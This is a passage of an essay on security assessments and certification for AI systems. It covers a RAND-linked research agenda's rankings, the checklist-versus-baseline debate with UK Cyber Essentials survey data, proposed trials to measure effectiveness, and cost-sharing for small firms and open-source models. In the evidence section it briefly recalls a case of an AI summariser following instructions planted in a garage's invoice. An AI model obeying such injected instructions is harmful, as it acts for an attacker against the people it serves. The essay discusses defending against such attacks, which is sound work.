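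This agenda ranks assessment protocols seventh in importance. The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, then held a workshop where 14 experts, half of them from industry, added ideas and rated each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to a steeper scale before averaging them, counting a 5 as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10. Assessment protocols averaged 36.8, and the top project, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, averaged 46.9.

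Assessment protocols ranked seventh, but the exact rank means little. With 14 experts, one who changes a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90/14, or 6.4 points, to a project's average. Two such changes would have moved assessment protocols to first place. The experts also disagreed about this project more than they did about the average project.

Seven other experts estimated the effort that each project would take. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness as

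importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

so a project scores lower if many people are already working on it. Assessment protocols came second by this measure, behind a free library of security resources. That is a surprisingly good result for work that, according to the same paper, partly depends on research breakthroughs. Irregular, the firm that sells such assessments, helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute that worked with it, told its independent reviewers about this interest and asked them to look for bias in the method.

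### Do checklists improve security?

Gekker and colleagues warn that compliance may become a box-checking exercise. Once a certificate depends on a measure, firms have a reason to improve their score on it instead of their security. If assessors count how many staff have completed AI training, a firm can raise the number by showing staff a ten-minute video. A certificate can also lead managers to overestimate their firm's security. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator moved away from inspections based only on compliance and towards inspections focused on the largest risks.

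Supporters of a common baseline reply that it gives buyers specific requirements to demand and removes basic failures. Such failures are common. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 47% of UK businesses require a second login step anywhere, and only 34% have a policy to install security updates within 14 days.

The UK survey also covers an existing checklist, Cyber Essentials. This government-backed certificate covers basic technical controls in five areas, including firewalls and software updates. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an outside technical assessment. Some interviewees described what the critics fear. One charity's representative had never found the standard very useful but was considering the Plus certificate because insurers increasingly ask for it. A manufacturer couldn't qualify because its machines run on old software.

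Others described the benefits. One firm found gaps in its security while preparing for the assessment. A small technology business was looking into the certificate only because clients had asked for it, and a large property company now requires the Plus version from every new supplier.

| UK businesses | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Large: require some security certificate from suppliers | 21% | 41% |
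| Large: require Cyber Essentials from suppliers | 10% | 26% |
| Large: hold Cyber Essentials | 21% | 35% |
| Small: hold Cyber Essentials | 5% | 12% |
| Small: carried out a security risk assessment | 48% | 41% |
| Small: have a formal security policy | 59% | 52% |
| Small: have a continuity plan that covers cyber security | 53% | 44% |

Large buyers demanded certificates more often, and more small businesses obtained them, as supporters of a baseline would expect. In the same year, small businesses became less likely to assess their risks or plan for an attack, which fits the critics' view. But certification doesn't test for risk assessments or continuity plans, and the 88% of small businesses without a certificate could account for the whole decline. The decline also only returned these practices to about their level two years earlier. The survey can't settle the dispute, but it suggests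 that buyers' demands influence suppliers.

### What evidence would settle it

Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether firms that score well have fewer incidents.

The most convincing evidence that assessment works would be fewer serious AI incidents among assessed firms, but this is also the hardest to show. Researchers could offer a free assessment to a randomly chosen half of a group of firms and compare the two halves a year later. Suppose that 4% of unassessed firms suffer a serious incident in a year, and that assessment halves this to 2%. The researchers would need about 1,140 firms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to look for incidents themselves, because assessed firms may notice more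 of the incidents they have.

Controlled attacks would give an answer sooner. Testers who don't know which firms have been assessed could spend a fixed number of days attacking each firm, with its permission. If they broke into 60% of unassessed firms and 40% of assessed ones, about 95 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

If assessed firms did no better than other firms, the critics would be right about that checklist. It seems most likely that assessed firms would resist stolen passwords better but their AI systems would follow planted instructions just as often. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls and updates, and neither would have stopped the summariser from following the instructions in the garage's invoice. Such a result would support a baseline for ordinary security and show that AI needs separate tests.

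### Cost, small firms and open-source developers

Even a firm of five people that switches on an AI feature must meet the operator's duties in EN 304 223 if it wants to claim conformity. In UK businesses with fewer than ten employees, the person in charge of security is usually the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% have somebody in an IT role doing the job. Firms like these will not hire anyone to run adaptive attacks on a chatbot. One small health-care business told the UK researchers that it couldn't simply spend £18,000 on new computers.

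DSIT and the Home Office found that 64% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees use an external security provider. A provider that manages the same office software for 300 clients could review a new AI feature once and apply the same settings for all of them.

An audit at the supplier spreads the cost further, across all its customers. Suppose an independent test of the summariser costs the insurer €20,000. After closing every route for leaks, the insurer expects to lose only €6,000 a year from them, so the test isn't worth buying for that risk alone. If the supplier pays €200,000 for a much deeper test and has 10,000 customers, the cost is €20 each. Customers would still have to check their own settings and permissions, but this costs much less than testing a model. Kim and colleagues favour standard procedures partly because many organisations can't afford to design their own. Gekker and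 colleagues want them to be modular, with deeper checks for the most sensitive systems.

Developers who give a model away have no customers to share the cost of meeting the requirements. Volunteers can sign their files, publish hashes and list known limits for little money, but they can't pay for a yearly audit, and they often don't know who uses their work. If buyers start to require certificates for every component, firms may abandon sound open-source models because nobody paid to have them assessed. IBM found similar incident rates for open-source and supplier-provided AI, which gives no reason to treat open-source models as a worse risk, though the comparison covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach.

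It would be fairer for the firms that profit from a free model to pay for its assessment. If 200 firms shared the cost of a €100,000 test of the text model the insurer downloaded, each would pay €500, and the developer could publish the results. Until somebody organises this, the insurer can at least send the developer its own test results.
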